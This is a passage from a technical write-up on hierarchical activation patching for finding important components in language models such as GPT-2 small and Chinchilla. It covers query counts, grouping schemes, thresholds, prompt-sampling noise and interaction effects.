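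These counts are for a single prompt pair and grow in proportion to the number of pairs, so 250 queries per pair on a set of 120 pairs take 30,000 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues mention this as a disadvantage of both algorithms compared with patching random subsets of components. For a single prompt pair, they recommend trying Blocks in particular when patching everything takes too long and gradient estimates may be unreliable, because its results are easy to interpret. Blocks is also easier to check by hand because it has only one layer of groups.

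### Postponing weak groups or discarding them

Hierarchical patching is a best-first search. It works on the most promising group found so far and leaves weaker groups until later, but never discards them. With a large enough budget, it eventually patches every component. For the 81 components, this would take 121 queries, more than testing each component directly, because the search also queries the groups.

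Methods that explain image classifiers by finding the important regions of an image use the same approach. *ShapBPT* (2026) is limited to a fixed number of model evaluations and always splits the region with the largest total Shapley value, which measures a region's average contribution when it is combined with the others. Each split uses two evaluations.

A threshold search instead discards any group whose effect is at or below a cut-off, and stops when no groups are left to split. *Sequential bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) used this rule in an early version of the factor-screening method described above. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) applies it to images, dividing a region further only if its Shapley value exceeds a set tolerance. The number of queries depends on how many groups pass the cut-off, so the researcher can't fix that number beforehand.

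A single best-first run includes the threshold searches for a whole range of cut-offs, so a researcher can choose between them after seeing the results. Suppose the researcher runs Hierarchical one query at a time and stops when the highest priority in the queue first falls to τ or below. The search will have patched exactly the blocks whose enclosing blocks all had effects above τ, and a threshold search with cut-off τ would have patched the same blocks.

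Best-first search can return to a group it has passed over, whereas a threshold search discards the group's members permanently. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches simulated nervous systems from whole classes of cells down to single neurons, and keeps a neuron only if it has kept every group that contains it. The paper warns that coarse screening can permanently exclude a circuit whose parts are spread over many groups. A best-first search can still reach such a circuit, but in a large model the budget will often run out first, and the circuit will be missed anyway.

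Knowing when to stop is also harder in patching than in factor screening. *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson, 2003) assumes that all effects have the same sign, so a group's effect is an upper limit on the effect of each member. This limit fell as the search of the Ericsson supply chain went on. When the search stopped, no remaining factor could have an effect above 12,792, while the smallest effect on the shortlist was 241,809. This is a good reason to stop if the assumptions hold. In patching, effects of opposite sign may cancel, so a highest remaining priority of 0.01 doesn't imply that every remaining component has an effect below 0.01.

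### Inferring a sibling's effect by subtraction

When Hierarchical splits a block, it patches all B sub-blocks. If effects add, it could skip one of them. For a block S that splits into S₁, S₂ and S₃,

I(S₃) = I(S) − I(S₁) − I(S₂),

and the search has already measured I(S). Among the 81 components, the whole set had an effect of 7 and the first two thirds had effects of 2 and 5, so the last third must have an effect of 0. The subtraction needs the signs of the effects, whereas Hierarchical as published records only absolute values.

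Each split then takes B − 1 queries instead of B, so isolating one component takes (B − 1) · log_B(n) queries. The best whole-number branching factor becomes B = 2, which minimizes this count. Finding one important neuron among 36,864 by halving takes 16 splits at one query each, compared with up to 30 queries when the search divides blocks into thirds and patches all three.

Bettonvil's comparison for 1,024 factors shows a similar saving. The original version of sequential bifurcation, which Jacoby and Harrison published in 1962, measured both halves of every group and needed up to 127 runs to find eight important factors. Bettonvil's version measures one half and infers the other, and needs at most 65. For k important factors among 2^m, its worst case is

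2 + (the sum of min(k, 2^(j−1)) for j from 1 to m) runs,

which gives the maximum of 137 runs quoted earlier for ten factors among 36,864. The initial 2 stands for the runs with all factors low and all factors high. In patching, the first of these is the clean run, which the researcher needs anyway.

Calculating the last sub-block's effect by subtraction saves a measurement but removes a check on additivity. If the search measures every sub-block, the researcher can compare the sum of their effects with the effect of the whole block. Any difference is due to interactions between components in different sub-blocks. A large difference shows that additivity has failed at this split, but a matching total doesn't rule out interactions, since they may cancel. With subtraction, the total always matches because the last effect is defined as whatever remains after the others are subtracted from the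 whole.

Suppose a block has an effect of 5 that comes entirely from two redundant components, one in each half. Measuring both halves gives 0 and 0, and the missing 5 shows that the halves interact. A search that measures only the first half gets 0 and wrongly attributes all 5 to the second. The version of binary splitting in *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2019) makes the same inference from yes/no results, so it would make the same mistake.

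Errors of this kind can build up if the search subtracts from a value it inferred earlier. If the search reaches a component by taking the inferred half at every split, the component's estimated effect is the effect of the whole set minus the effects of all the groups measured along the way. In the pairwise model, this estimate equals the component's true effect, plus every interaction between it and the other components, plus every interaction between members of different measured groups, even though these last interactions don't involve the component.

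Bettonvil found a similar problem with random noise. In an earlier design, which measured one half of each group with all other factors low, the variance of the worst estimate was (m² − m + 2)σ², where m is the number of levels of halving and σ² is the variance of a single run. For m = 16, this is 242σ². In the later design, described above with factor screening, each effect is estimated as the difference between two runs, so the variance of the estimate is 2σ² at any level.

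A patching search could also use the later design, but it would then measure each group with every earlier component in the ordering already patched, so the model might no longer be doing the task at all. The earlier design keeps the rest of the model clean when it patches a group, which fits the definition of a noising effect, but it lets errors build up.

Patching each reported component by itself removes the false ones from the final list and takes one query per component, or ten for the ten neurons. Even with these ten, halving with subtraction needs fewer than 150 queries, compared with up to 250 for Hierarchical with ten levels. But if a reported component turns out to have no effect, the researcher still doesn't know what caused the group effect that led the search to that component. To find the split where the effect disappeared, they would have to go back and patch the groups whose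 effects they had only inferred by subtraction.

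## How components are divided into groups

Hierarchical patching works with any division of the components into nested groups. Kramár and colleagues shuffle the components at random, but a researcher could instead follow the model's architecture, cluster components with similar activity, or group the components with the highest gradient scores. The choice affects how many queries the search needs. It also affects how to interpret a group's effect, because components that feed into each other or back each other up interact when the researcher patches them together.

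### Why concentrating important components saves queries

Suppose that blocks again split into three, and that three of the 81 components have an effect of 1 while the others have none. If all three are in the same block of three, the search needs 13 queries, the same as for a single component. If they are in different thirds of the set, the search splits three blocks at each of the last three levels and needs 31 queries. The average over random shuffles is about 27, so shuffling usually comes close to the worst case.

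The right group is also easier to pick out when the important components are concentrated in it. Suppose ten of GPT-2 small's neurons each have an effect of 1, the rest each have an effect of 0.001 in the same direction, and a layer's effect is the sum of its neurons' effects. If all ten are in one layer, that layer has an effect of 13.1, while every other layer has an effect of 3.1. If they are in ten different layers, each of those layers has an effect of only 4.1, which is much harder to tell apart from 3.1.

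### Following the architecture

The most obvious tree starts with layers, splits each layer into its attention block and MLP block, and then splits attention blocks into heads and MLP blocks into neurons. Patching a block's output is the same as patching all its heads or neurons at once, because the output is the sum of their contributions. Each group is also meaningful by itself, so a researcher who stops the search halfway still learns, for example, that the MLP block in layer 3 matters.

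Researchers often divide components into groups by hand. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller units. The last step is path patching. The researcher lets a patch affect only one chosen downstream component, to find out which components interact. Strictly speaking, the residual stream isn't a group of components. Patching it at layer 10 replaces everything earlier layers have written at that position, but other positions have already read the clean values in layers 1 to 9. If the researcher patched all the earlier components at that position instead, the other positions would read corrupted values.

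Some researchers patch a window of several consecutive layers and slide it through the model, as Meng and colleagues (2022) did in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A window can reveal a contribution that is spread too thinly over neighbouring layers to show up in any one of them. Sliding windows overlap, though, so they don't form a tree. If effects add, moving a window of w layers forward by one layer changes its effect by

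I(layer that enters) − I(layer that leaves).

A rise could therefore mean either that the new layer matters or that the old one was suppressing the behaviour. The researcher has to patch single layers to find out which.

Researchers can also split components by token position. In the Barcelona example, they can leave out the positions before the city's name because patching there has no effect.

The number of queries an architectural tree saves depends on how it divides the large blocks. There are no natural groups between an MLP block and its neurons, and testing each neuron separately takes 3,072 queries per block in GPT-2 small, so the researcher needs artificial groups, such as random thirds. Suppose that ten neurons matter and the search patches the 12 MLP blocks first, then uses random thirds within them. It needs at most 201 queries if all ten neurons are in one block, and at most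 252 if they are in ten different blocks. The best random tree in the previous section needed at most 227, so following the architecture makes little difference to the number of queries. Most of the queries are for searching within a block, and knowing the block doesn't help with that. The better reason to follow the architecture is that its groups are meaningful.

### Shuffling at random

A random shuffle uses no information about the model. Its groups mix layers and positions, so a large group effect isn't useful until the search has split the group further. But a shuffle doesn't depend on a guess about where the important components are, and the researcher can repeat it. Kramár and colleagues ran each setting of their algorithms with five random seeds. An architectural tree always puts the same components together, but each new shuffle groups a component with different ones, so if another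 component cancels its effect in one run, it probably won't in the next.

### Clustering by correlated activity

Some neurons matter only in combination with others. Finding them by ablation (removing or overwriting neurons and observing how the output changes) would require trying every combination, which is infeasible for a large model. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists several approximations, including grouping similar neurons first.

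Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, developed a way to form such groups. They studied BERT and XLNet, two language models from before the current generation, and recorded each neuron's activation on every word of a text of about 44,000 tokens. For each pair of neurons x and y, they then calculated a distance,

1 − |correlation of x and y|,

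which is 0 if the two activations always rise and fall together, or always move in exactly opposite directions. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the closest clusters, which yields a tree that a patching search could use directly.

They tested the clusters by keeping one random neuron from each and training classifiers on only the neurons they kept. With fairly loose clusters, they could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy on a range of language tasks. With much tighter clusters, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers. This suggests, but only weakly, that clustering would produce groups similar to those of an architectural tree. A "neuron" here is one entry of a layer's output vector, not a neuron inside an MLP block. Each layer's output includes the previous layer's, carried forward by the residual stream,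 so we should expect neighbouring layers to correlate.

Neurons with similar activity can also have different effects on the output. Dalvi and colleagues call two neurons redundant if they carry the same information, which a classifier can detect, but redundancy in patching depends on how later layers use the neurons. Two neurons might respond identically to "Barcelona" while one raises the score of "Spain" and the other lowers it by the same amount. Clustering would put them together, and their group effect would be zero. Clustering also groups neurons whose activities move in opposite directions, and their effects cancel if later layers use them in the same way. A researcher who clusters neurons for patching should therefore check whether the estimated effects within each cluster have the same sign.

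### Ordering by a gradient score

Attribution patching estimates each component's importance with little compute. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to choose which components to patch individually first. A researcher could also sort the components by estimated importance before forming groups, so that those most likely to be important are in the same group.

Sorting by score is useful only if the scores are moderately accurate. If the ten important neurons have the ten highest scores, ten individual patches find them without any groups. If the scores are no better than chance, sorting by them is equivalent to ordering the neurons at random. But if the ten neurons are among the top 610, patching these one by one takes up to 610 queries, whereas splitting them into thirds takes at most 130, compared with 227 for the random tree. One further query on the other 36,254 neurons is a rough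 check on whether any important neurons were ranked too low.

The scores also have signs, so a researcher can put components with positive and negative estimates in separate groups. This can reduce cancellation and bring the groups closer to sequential bifurcation's assumption that all effects have the same sign. The main risk is that the gradient badly underestimates an important component. Sorting then groups that component with the weakest ones, where the search may never reach it.

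*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023), an early study of a large model, uses another score that takes little compute. It studies how Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% of these right, while a 7-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing. The score for each attention head and MLP block is its direct effect, which is how much its output raises the correct letter's logit without passing through later components. One forward pass per prompt is enough to calculate this for all 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks at the final token.

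They averaged the direct effects over 128 prompts. Just 45 units (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. They then patched each of the 45 separately, and finally all of them together, which recovered almost all of the model's performance. They didn't start with whole layers or split any MLP block, though they suggest neurons or groups of neurons as better units for future work.

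The direct effects predicted the patching effects only roughly. The two units with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, which the paper could not fully explain. Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger patching effect than its direct effect suggested, because later heads use its output. Components before the final token can't affect the answer directly, so if a researcher sorted all of Chinchilla's components by direct effect, every component at an earlier token would tie for last place.

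### When related components share a group

The 45 units include head 18 and some of the later heads that depend on it. When a researcher patches all of them together, the patch overwrites the later heads directly, so the part of head 18's effect that passes through them adds nothing to the result.

Putting heads that depend on each other in the same group can mislead a search. Suppose head A passes a name to head B, and B uses it to raise the right answer's score. Patching either head, or both, has an effect of 2. The group {A, B} therefore ranks below a group of two unrelated heads with effects of 1.5 each, which add up to 3, even though A and B are individually more important. If the search infers B's effect by subtracting A's effect from the group's, it gets 2 − 2 = 0 and misses B. In separate groups, A and B would each give their group an effect of 2.

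Backup heads are redundant, so patching a group can reveal them only if they are in the same group, which is a reason to use clustering. But the effect disappears when the search separates them, so the researcher has to report the pair rather than either head alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a chain to an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and backup heads to an OR gate, which needs only one.

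Different groupings put different kinds of related components together. Heads in the same attention block run in parallel and can't feed into each other, so the block contains no chains, but it may contain backups. A window of layers can contain both. Small random groups separate most pairs of either kind.

### Why large patches behave less linearly

Even among unrelated components, small interactions can add up in a large group, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. Suppose each component has an effect of 0.01 and each pair an interaction of −0.0001. In a group of ten, the individual effects add up to 0.1 and the 45 interactions to −0.0045, so the group effect is less than 5% below the sum of the individual effects. In a group of 100, the individual effects add up to 1 and the 4,950 interactions to −0.495, so the group effect is only about half the sum.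 The error grows more slowly if the interactions have mixed signs and partly cancel.

Layer normalization adds an interaction that affects every component. Before each block, and before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Lieberum and colleagues point out that if this divisor were fixed, each component's direct contribution to the logits would be linear. In Chinchilla, patching one component barely changes the final divisor, because the last few layers largely determine it. They warn that treating the divisor as fixed may become inaccurate when a researcher removes components in those layers.

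For example, suppose a residual stream has two directions, one for "Spain" and one for "China", and each of ten components adds 1 to the "Spain" direction on the clean input and 1 to the "China" direction on the corrupted input. The clean stream is (10, 0), and normalization divides it by its length, 10, giving a logit difference of 1. Patching one component gives (9, 1), which has length 9.06 and a logit difference of 0.883, so the effect is 0.117. Patching all ten gives (0, 10) and a logit difference of −1, so the effect is 2, but the ten individual effects add up to only 1.17. If the divisor stayed at 10, each component would have an effect of 0.2, and these would add up to 2.

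The same example shows why gradient estimates are less reliable for large groups. Attribution patching gives 0.1 for one component, close to the true 0.117, but 1 for all ten, half the true effect. Nanda suggested holding the divisor fixed when estimating the effects of large patches. Here, this gives 0.2 for one component, which is worse, and 2 for all ten, which is exact. Kramár and colleagues analysed normalization by itself and also found that fixing the divisor almost always improves the estimate if the patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, but often worsens it if the patch is small.

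Actual patching measures the effect of a large group correctly, however nonlinear the network is, but it is hard to infer each member's effect from the result. Kramár and colleagues expect whole layers and windows of layers to behave less linearly than heads or neurons, but they tested only the smaller units. When they patched random subsets, including more than about 3% of the components at a time consistently gave worse results. This may be partly because larger subsets contain more unrelated effects, which make each member's effect harder to isolate.

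There is reason to skip the top of the tree, where each patch replaces a third of the model or more. For the ten neurons in GPT-2 small, starting from 51 random blocks instead of 17 raises the maximum number of queries by only four. In an architectural tree, starting with single layers rather than windows has a similar advantage.

### Learning masks at several levels at once

Instead of testing coarse groups first, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train a model to choose blocks, heads and neurons at the same time. Each of these units has a mask m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

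m · (clean activation) + (1 − m) · (corrupted activation).

A mask of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a mask of 0 patches it as in noising. The model's own weights stay fixed. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 mask parameters, about one for each block, head and neuron, which implies that each mask applies at every token position.

Training minimizes

(1 − λ)(faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ · (sum of the sparsity penalties).

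The faithfulness loss uses KL divergence to measure how much the masked model's output probabilities differ from the full model's. The task loss is positive unless the correct answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin. Each sparsity penalty is the probability that a mask is above zero, so training lowers the penalty by switching units off. Because there are far more neurons than blocks, Haider and colleagues rescale the penalties so each level counts equally. The weight λ controls how strongly training favours a small circuit, and they chose values between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and task.

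During training, each mask's value is sampled at random and is often exactly 0 or 1. A learned parameter controls how likely the mask is to be open. After training, Haider and colleagues keep the units whose masks are more likely than not to be above zero and switch off the rest. They also switch off every child of a switched-off parent, so switching off an MLP block switches off all its neurons.

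The method was tested on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. The table compares its results on GPT-2 small with those of Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for the connections between components.

| | Indirect object | Gendered pronouns | Later year |
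|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads switched off | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| MLP blocks switched off | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| MLP neurons switched off | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.466 | 0.337 | 0.048 |
| Accuracy of Edge Pruning | 95.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| KL divergence of Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 0.070 | 0.044 |

The circuits are small and still get the right answer, but they reproduce the full model's probabilities less closely than Edge Pruning's circuits do, especially on the first two tasks. Edge Pruning removed no MLP neurons, but it treats each MLP block as a single unit and cannot remove individual neurons, so the comparison is one-sided. Much of the neuron sparsity comes from switching off whole blocks. For indirect object identification, six switched-off MLP blocks account for 50 of the 73.6 percentage points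 of sparsity, and the other six keep just over half of their neurons.

The circuits seem to support architectural grouping. For indirect object identification, the 34 remaining heads are in only six of the 12 attention blocks. If 34 heads were placed at random, fewer than one block would be empty on average. However, the training rewards closing whole blocks, so it would tend to produce this pattern anyway. Edge Pruning kept 82 heads on the same task, with some in every layer.

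The method also works on larger models. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy was at least 95% on all three tasks. For the task about years, the circuit kept all 25 heads in each of four layers and none in the other layers. Haider and colleagues conclude that the computation is highly localized, but the head masks also did not distinguish between heads within those four layers.

Joint training differs from sequential splitting mainly in when it permanently discards components. A threshold search can discard a group after a single measurement. In joint training, a block's mask and its neurons' masks change together over hundreds of passes through the data. A block that is usually closed still opens in some random samples, so training can still detect whether its neurons help. The final step makes the masks permanent, and it can still remove an important neuron if the rest of its block doesn't help enough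 to offset the penalty.

The two methods also test components under different conditions. Hierarchical patching corrupts one group and leaves the rest of the model clean, whereas joint training corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. If there are two backup heads, removing both therefore raises the loss, so joint training tends to keep one, but the sparsity penalty favors dropping the other. Joint training produces one working circuit but doesn't measure individual effects or rank components, so a researcher who wants to know how much each component matters still has to patch it separately.

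Training for GPT-2 small took just under six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. Each of up to 200 examples was used 500 times, for a total of up to about 100,000 uses, and each use required a backward pass as well as runs on both inputs. By comparison, at 250 queries per prompt pair, Hierarchical would need 50,000 forward passes to find ten important neurons for each of 200 pairs.

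## Deciding which groups to split: thresholds, noise and averaging over prompts

However a researcher forms the groups, they must decide after measuring each group's effect whether to split the group now, leave it until later, or discard it. This is difficult because a group's effect combines the effects of many components and varies from prompt to prompt.

### Fixed and scaled thresholds

The simplest rule is to split every group whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold τ. *Controlled Sequential Bifurcation* (Wan, Ankenman and Nelson, 2003) uses this rule for factor screening and applies the same τ to large groups and single factors. Like other versions of sequential bifurcation, it assumes that all effects have the same sign, so the rule discards a group containing an important factor only when noise causes an error.

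The drawback is that many small effects can exceed the threshold together. Take GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons again, and suppose that ten have an effect of 1, the others have an effect of 0.001 each in the same direction, and effects add. With τ = 0.5, each unimportant neuron is far below the threshold, but any group of more than 500 of them exceeds it.

| Neurons in the group | Effect with no important neuron | Effect with one | Fixed threshold | Scaled threshold |
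|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 4.608 | 5.607 | 0.5 | 5.108 |
| 576 | 0.576 | 1.575 | 0.5 | 1.076 |
| 288 | 0.288 | 1.287 | 0.5 | 0.788 |
| 36 | 0.036 | 1.035 | 0.5 | 0.536 |

A search that starts with the whole set and halves every group makes 127 queries before it reaches groups small enough to discard, which have 288 components each. It then makes 128 more queries, one for each of these groups. Starting with the groups of 288 would have taken only those 128 queries.

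Wan and colleagues tried an extreme case in which ten factors each have an effect exactly equal to the threshold. Their combined effect is ten times the threshold, so the group tests screen out almost nothing. Only the final tests of single factors prevent false positives.

A threshold can instead grow with the group if the researcher adds the expected total of the members' small effects to τ. The last column of the table does this with 0.001 per member, and it separates the two kinds of group at every size. Requiring a fixed average effect per member wouldn't work, because one important neuron among 288 raises the average by only about 0.0035. The researcher can estimate the total of the small effects during the search. If important components are rare, most groups at a given level contain none, so the median group effect at that level is close to this total.

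For large groups, the estimate has to be accurate. Suppose the small effects average 0.0012 in one group of 4,608 neurons and 0.0008 in another. The first group has an effect of 5.53 without any important neuron, while the second has an effect of only 4.69 even with one, so the search splits the first and discards the second.

How the threshold should scale with group size also depends on the signs of the small effects. If they are positive or negative at random, they mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of the group's size. For all 36,864 neurons, the sum would be around 0.19 in either direction, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would work even for the whole model.

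### Keeping the strongest groups

Another rule is to keep the m strongest groups at each level. Groups at the same level are about the same size, so a background they all share doesn't change their ranking. The researcher also knows the maximum number of queries in advance. For example, starting with 128 groups of 288 neurons and halving the ten strongest groups at each of nine further levels takes at most 128 + 9 × 20 = 308 queries.

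It is hard to choose m, the number of groups to keep at each level, without knowing how many components are important. If twelve important neurons are in different groups, a search with m = 10 discards at least two of them at the first level, however large their effects are. If only three neurons are important, at least seven of the ten groups it keeps contain none.

A search that ranks groups under a budget, as Hierarchical does, compares groups of different sizes, so a group of 4,608 unimportant neurons ranks above a group of 36 that contains an important one. Subtracting the estimated background from each group's effect before ranking would reduce this problem.

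### How many prompts a decision needs

Noise arises when the researcher wants the average effect over a whole class of prompts but measures it on a sample of N pairs. If the effect has standard deviation s across pairs, the standard error of the average is s/√N.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched the connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of the effects across prompts was often about half the mean. If the same is true of a component with an average effect of 1, its standard deviation s is 0.5, and the standard error is about 0.16 with ten prompt pairs and 0.05 with 100.

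For a component with a true average effect μ to pass the threshold with probability 0.95, the search needs about

N ≥ (1.645 · s / (μ − τ))² pairs,

assuming that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. With μ = 1 and s = 0.5, this is three pairs for a threshold of 0.5, 17 for 0.8, and 68 for 0.9. Halving the gap between the effect and the threshold quadruples the number of pairs.

Large groups can be noisier than their important members. The small effects add little to s if they vary independently across prompts, but they can add a lot if they rise and fall together. In the group of 4,608 neurons, the small effects total about 4.6. If this total also has a standard deviation of half its mean, s rises from 0.5 to about 2.4 for a group with one important neuron. The group then needs about 61 pairs, rather than three, to pass the scaled threshold reliably.

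The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Kramár and colleagues use one test set about choosing between "a" and "an" that has 100 pairs, but these were made by combining ten clean prompts with ten corrupted ones, so the set is a much smaller sample of English nouns than 100 independent pairs would be.

Wan and colleagues use two thresholds to handle noise. Effects above the lower one are important, and effects above the upper one are critical, so the search must detect them with high probability. The search first makes a few runs for each group. If the result is clearly above or below the lower threshold, the search classifies the group immediately. Otherwise it makes more runs, and the number needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap between the thresholds.

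*A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments* (Sanchez, Wan and Lucas, 2005) uses a later version that starts with five runs, adds one at a time, and stops once it can classify the group. A patching search could do the same with prompt pairs, so only borderline groups would need many.

Researchers can check whether their sample was large enough by resampling it. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and repeated their search for important connections on each. On average, two searches shared only 56% of the connections that either one found. If both found the same number, about 72% of each search's connections also appeared in the other. These searches used gradient estimates, which varied more across prompts than exact patching effects did, so a patching search should be more stable.

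Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 80% before calling a result stable. If a patching search stores each group's effect on each prompt pair, the researcher can resample these values without new forward passes to see which groups only just passed or failed.

### How misses build up over levels

A threshold search finds a component only if every group containing it passes. If each of these groups passes with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the search finds a component five levels down with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and one ten levels down with probability of about 0.60. Wan and colleagues' guarantee weakens with depth in the same way, because it covers the power of each test but not of the whole sequence.

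Compensating for this requires a moderate increase in the number of prompt pairs. To keep a component through five levels with probability 0.95, each test needs a success rate of about 0.99, which takes about twice as many pairs. Ten levels take about 2.4 times as many.

Errors are independent only if the search draws new prompts at each level. If it uses the same prompts throughout, a component whose effect happens to be weak on them is likely to fail at several levels, but the first failure already removes it. The probability of surviving five levels is then between 0.77 and 0.95.

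These figures can be too pessimistic when a component's group has other large effects with the same sign. Sanchez and colleagues simulated 511 factors, none with a negative effect. Their search detected essentially every critical factor, although each had to pass ten tests. About 60% of the factors had effects above the lower threshold, so the large groups passed easily. But when about half of the effects were negative, the same method found no important factor in 5,800 trials. In a patching search for rare components, a group's effect usually exceeds the threshold by less, because the group may contain only one of them.

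### Controlling false positives down the tree

Statisticians have a similar method for finding which of many variables influence an outcome. *Hierarchical testing of variable importance* (Meinshausen, 2008) arranges the variables in a tree and tests whether each group has any influence. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes how the procedure moves from larger groups to smaller ones and stops wherever a group shows no significant influence. The procedure can therefore report a group without identifying which member matters. This is useful when variables are highly correlated, and *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) recommends putting such variables in the same small group.

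Meinshausen proved that the procedure controls the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false positive anywhere in the tree. In its basic form, it tests a group S out of n variables at significance level α|S|/n, where |S| is the group's size. The proof is short:

1. Take the largest groups that contain no influential variable. They don't overlap.
2. Any false positive must be one of these groups or lie inside one. The procedure tests a smaller group only after the larger one has passed, so the first false positive must be one of these groups.
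3. Each has a probability of at most α|S|/n of passing by mistake. Their sizes add up to at most n, so the total probability is at most α.

This guarantee doesn't limit misses. If a group contains an important variable but the group's test isn't significant, the procedure never tests the members, and the guarantee doesn't count this as an error. Strict tests can make misses more common. With α = 0.05 and 36,864 neurons, a single neuron must be significant at a level of about 0.0000014, which requires an average effect at least 4.83 standard errors from zero. With five prompt pairs, a neuron with an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would pass only about 36% of the time, even if the researcher knew the standard deviation exactly.

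Controlling false positives doesn't always cause more misses. In the simulations of *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025), which used 124 variables in correlated blocks, adding familywise control didn't reduce power compared with the method the paper extended. This was observed in experiments and isn't guaranteed.

In patching, false positives are less serious than false negatives. Kramár and colleagues point out that verification reveals false positives, whereas finding false negatives could require patching every component. It therefore makes sense to use lenient tests for groups and a strict one for single components. Testing whether the effect differs from zero is also wrong for large groups, because with enough prompts even the 4,608 unimportant neurons have a statistically significant joint effect.

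### Effects that change sign between prompts

A component can make the right answer more likely on some prompts and less likely on others. If its effect is 1 on half of the prompt pairs and −1 on the other half, its average effect is 0, but its average absolute effect is 1. This component would score 0 under the definition of importance that Kramár and colleagues use for patching. For their gradient estimates, however, they take the absolute value on each pair before averaging, because effects often cancel across prompts, and this cancellation could hide an important component when the estimates are imprecise.

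They measure how much a component's effects cancel with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of I(n) over all pairs| / (sum of |I(n)| over all pairs).

The cancellation ratio is 0 if a component's effects all have the same sign across prompts and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of 3, 1 and −2 add up to 2, while their absolute values add up to 6, so the ratio is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Kramár and colleagues plotted the ratio on indirect object identification for models of various sizes, grouping components by their total absolute effect. They describe cancellation as frequent, but draw no conclusion about whether it grows or shrinks with model size. They also didn't measure how many important components a plain average would miss.

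Averaging absolute values can hide the fact that a large group's effects cancel out across prompts. If all 36,864 neurons had small effects whose signs changed at random from prompt to prompt, their joint effect would average out to zero over many prompts, but the average of its absolute values would stay at about 0.15 however many prompts the researcher used. Storing the signed effect for each pair lets the researcher compute both averages, and a large difference between them shows that the sign changes.

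Both averages are small for a component that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name. If such a component has an effect of 1 when that name is the answer and 0 otherwise, and there are six equally common names, both averages are about 0.17.

The wording of the prompts can matter even more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used a gradient method to find the important connections in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about singular and plural verbs. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Prompts in the same group relied on many of the same connections, but prompts in different groups shared almost none.

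Méloux and colleagues found more stability under paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 80%, but they compared results averaged over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the prompts about verbs. An average over many templates can be stable without describing any one of them well, so searching each template separately is safer if there is enough compute.

### The cost of averaging

Each prompt pair needs its own forward passes, so the search with 308 queries would take 36,960 passes on 120 pairs. Searching each pair separately would take about as many passes, and the researcher would then have 120 lists of components to combine.

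Using fewer pairs at the early levels reduces the number of passes. Suppose that the ten important neurons have an effect of 1 and the others have none. Using ten pairs for only the first 128 groups lowers the total to 22,880 passes, a 38% reduction. Using ten pairs at every level except the last lowers it to 5,280, an 86% reduction. The second reduction is larger because most of the queries come after the first level.

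With s = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, an important neuron still has a better than 99% chance of surviving the nine levels tested on ten pairs. Using three pairs instead would lower the total further, to 3,264 passes, but the chance of survival would fall to about 68% if the search drew new pairs each time.

Kramár and colleagues use a similar approach without groups. They patch every unverified component on one new pair, rank the components by their average absolute effect so far, verify the top few on all pairs, and repeat. With 120 pairs, they verify one in every 120 components each round, so patching and verification take about the same amount of compute. They note that this finds large effects early only if those effects show up on many pairs.

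The same problem affects a grouped search. A neuron might have an effect of 6 on one-sixth of the pairs and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 1, the same as the other important neurons, but ten random pairs have a 16% chance of including none of the pairs it affects. The search keeps this neuron 84% of the time if it uses the same ten pairs at all nine levels, but only about 20% of the time if it draws ten new pairs at each level. When the researcher knows what might cause the effect to vary between pairs, such as the name in the answer, the ten pairs should include every variant.

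## How interactions make a group's effect misleading

More prompts make the measurement of a group's effect more precise, but even a precise measurement can mislead a researcher about the group's members. Effects of opposite sign can cancel, and some components have no effect unless the researcher patches another component at the same time. A toy model with eight components shows which of these problems make a search fail.

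### Two important components among eight

Suppose eight components run in parallel, so patching one doesn't change the activations of the others. The search patches all eight together, then components 1–4 and 5–8, then pairs, and finally single components. It splits any group whose effect is above 0.5 in absolute value and discards the rest. Only two of the eight components matter.

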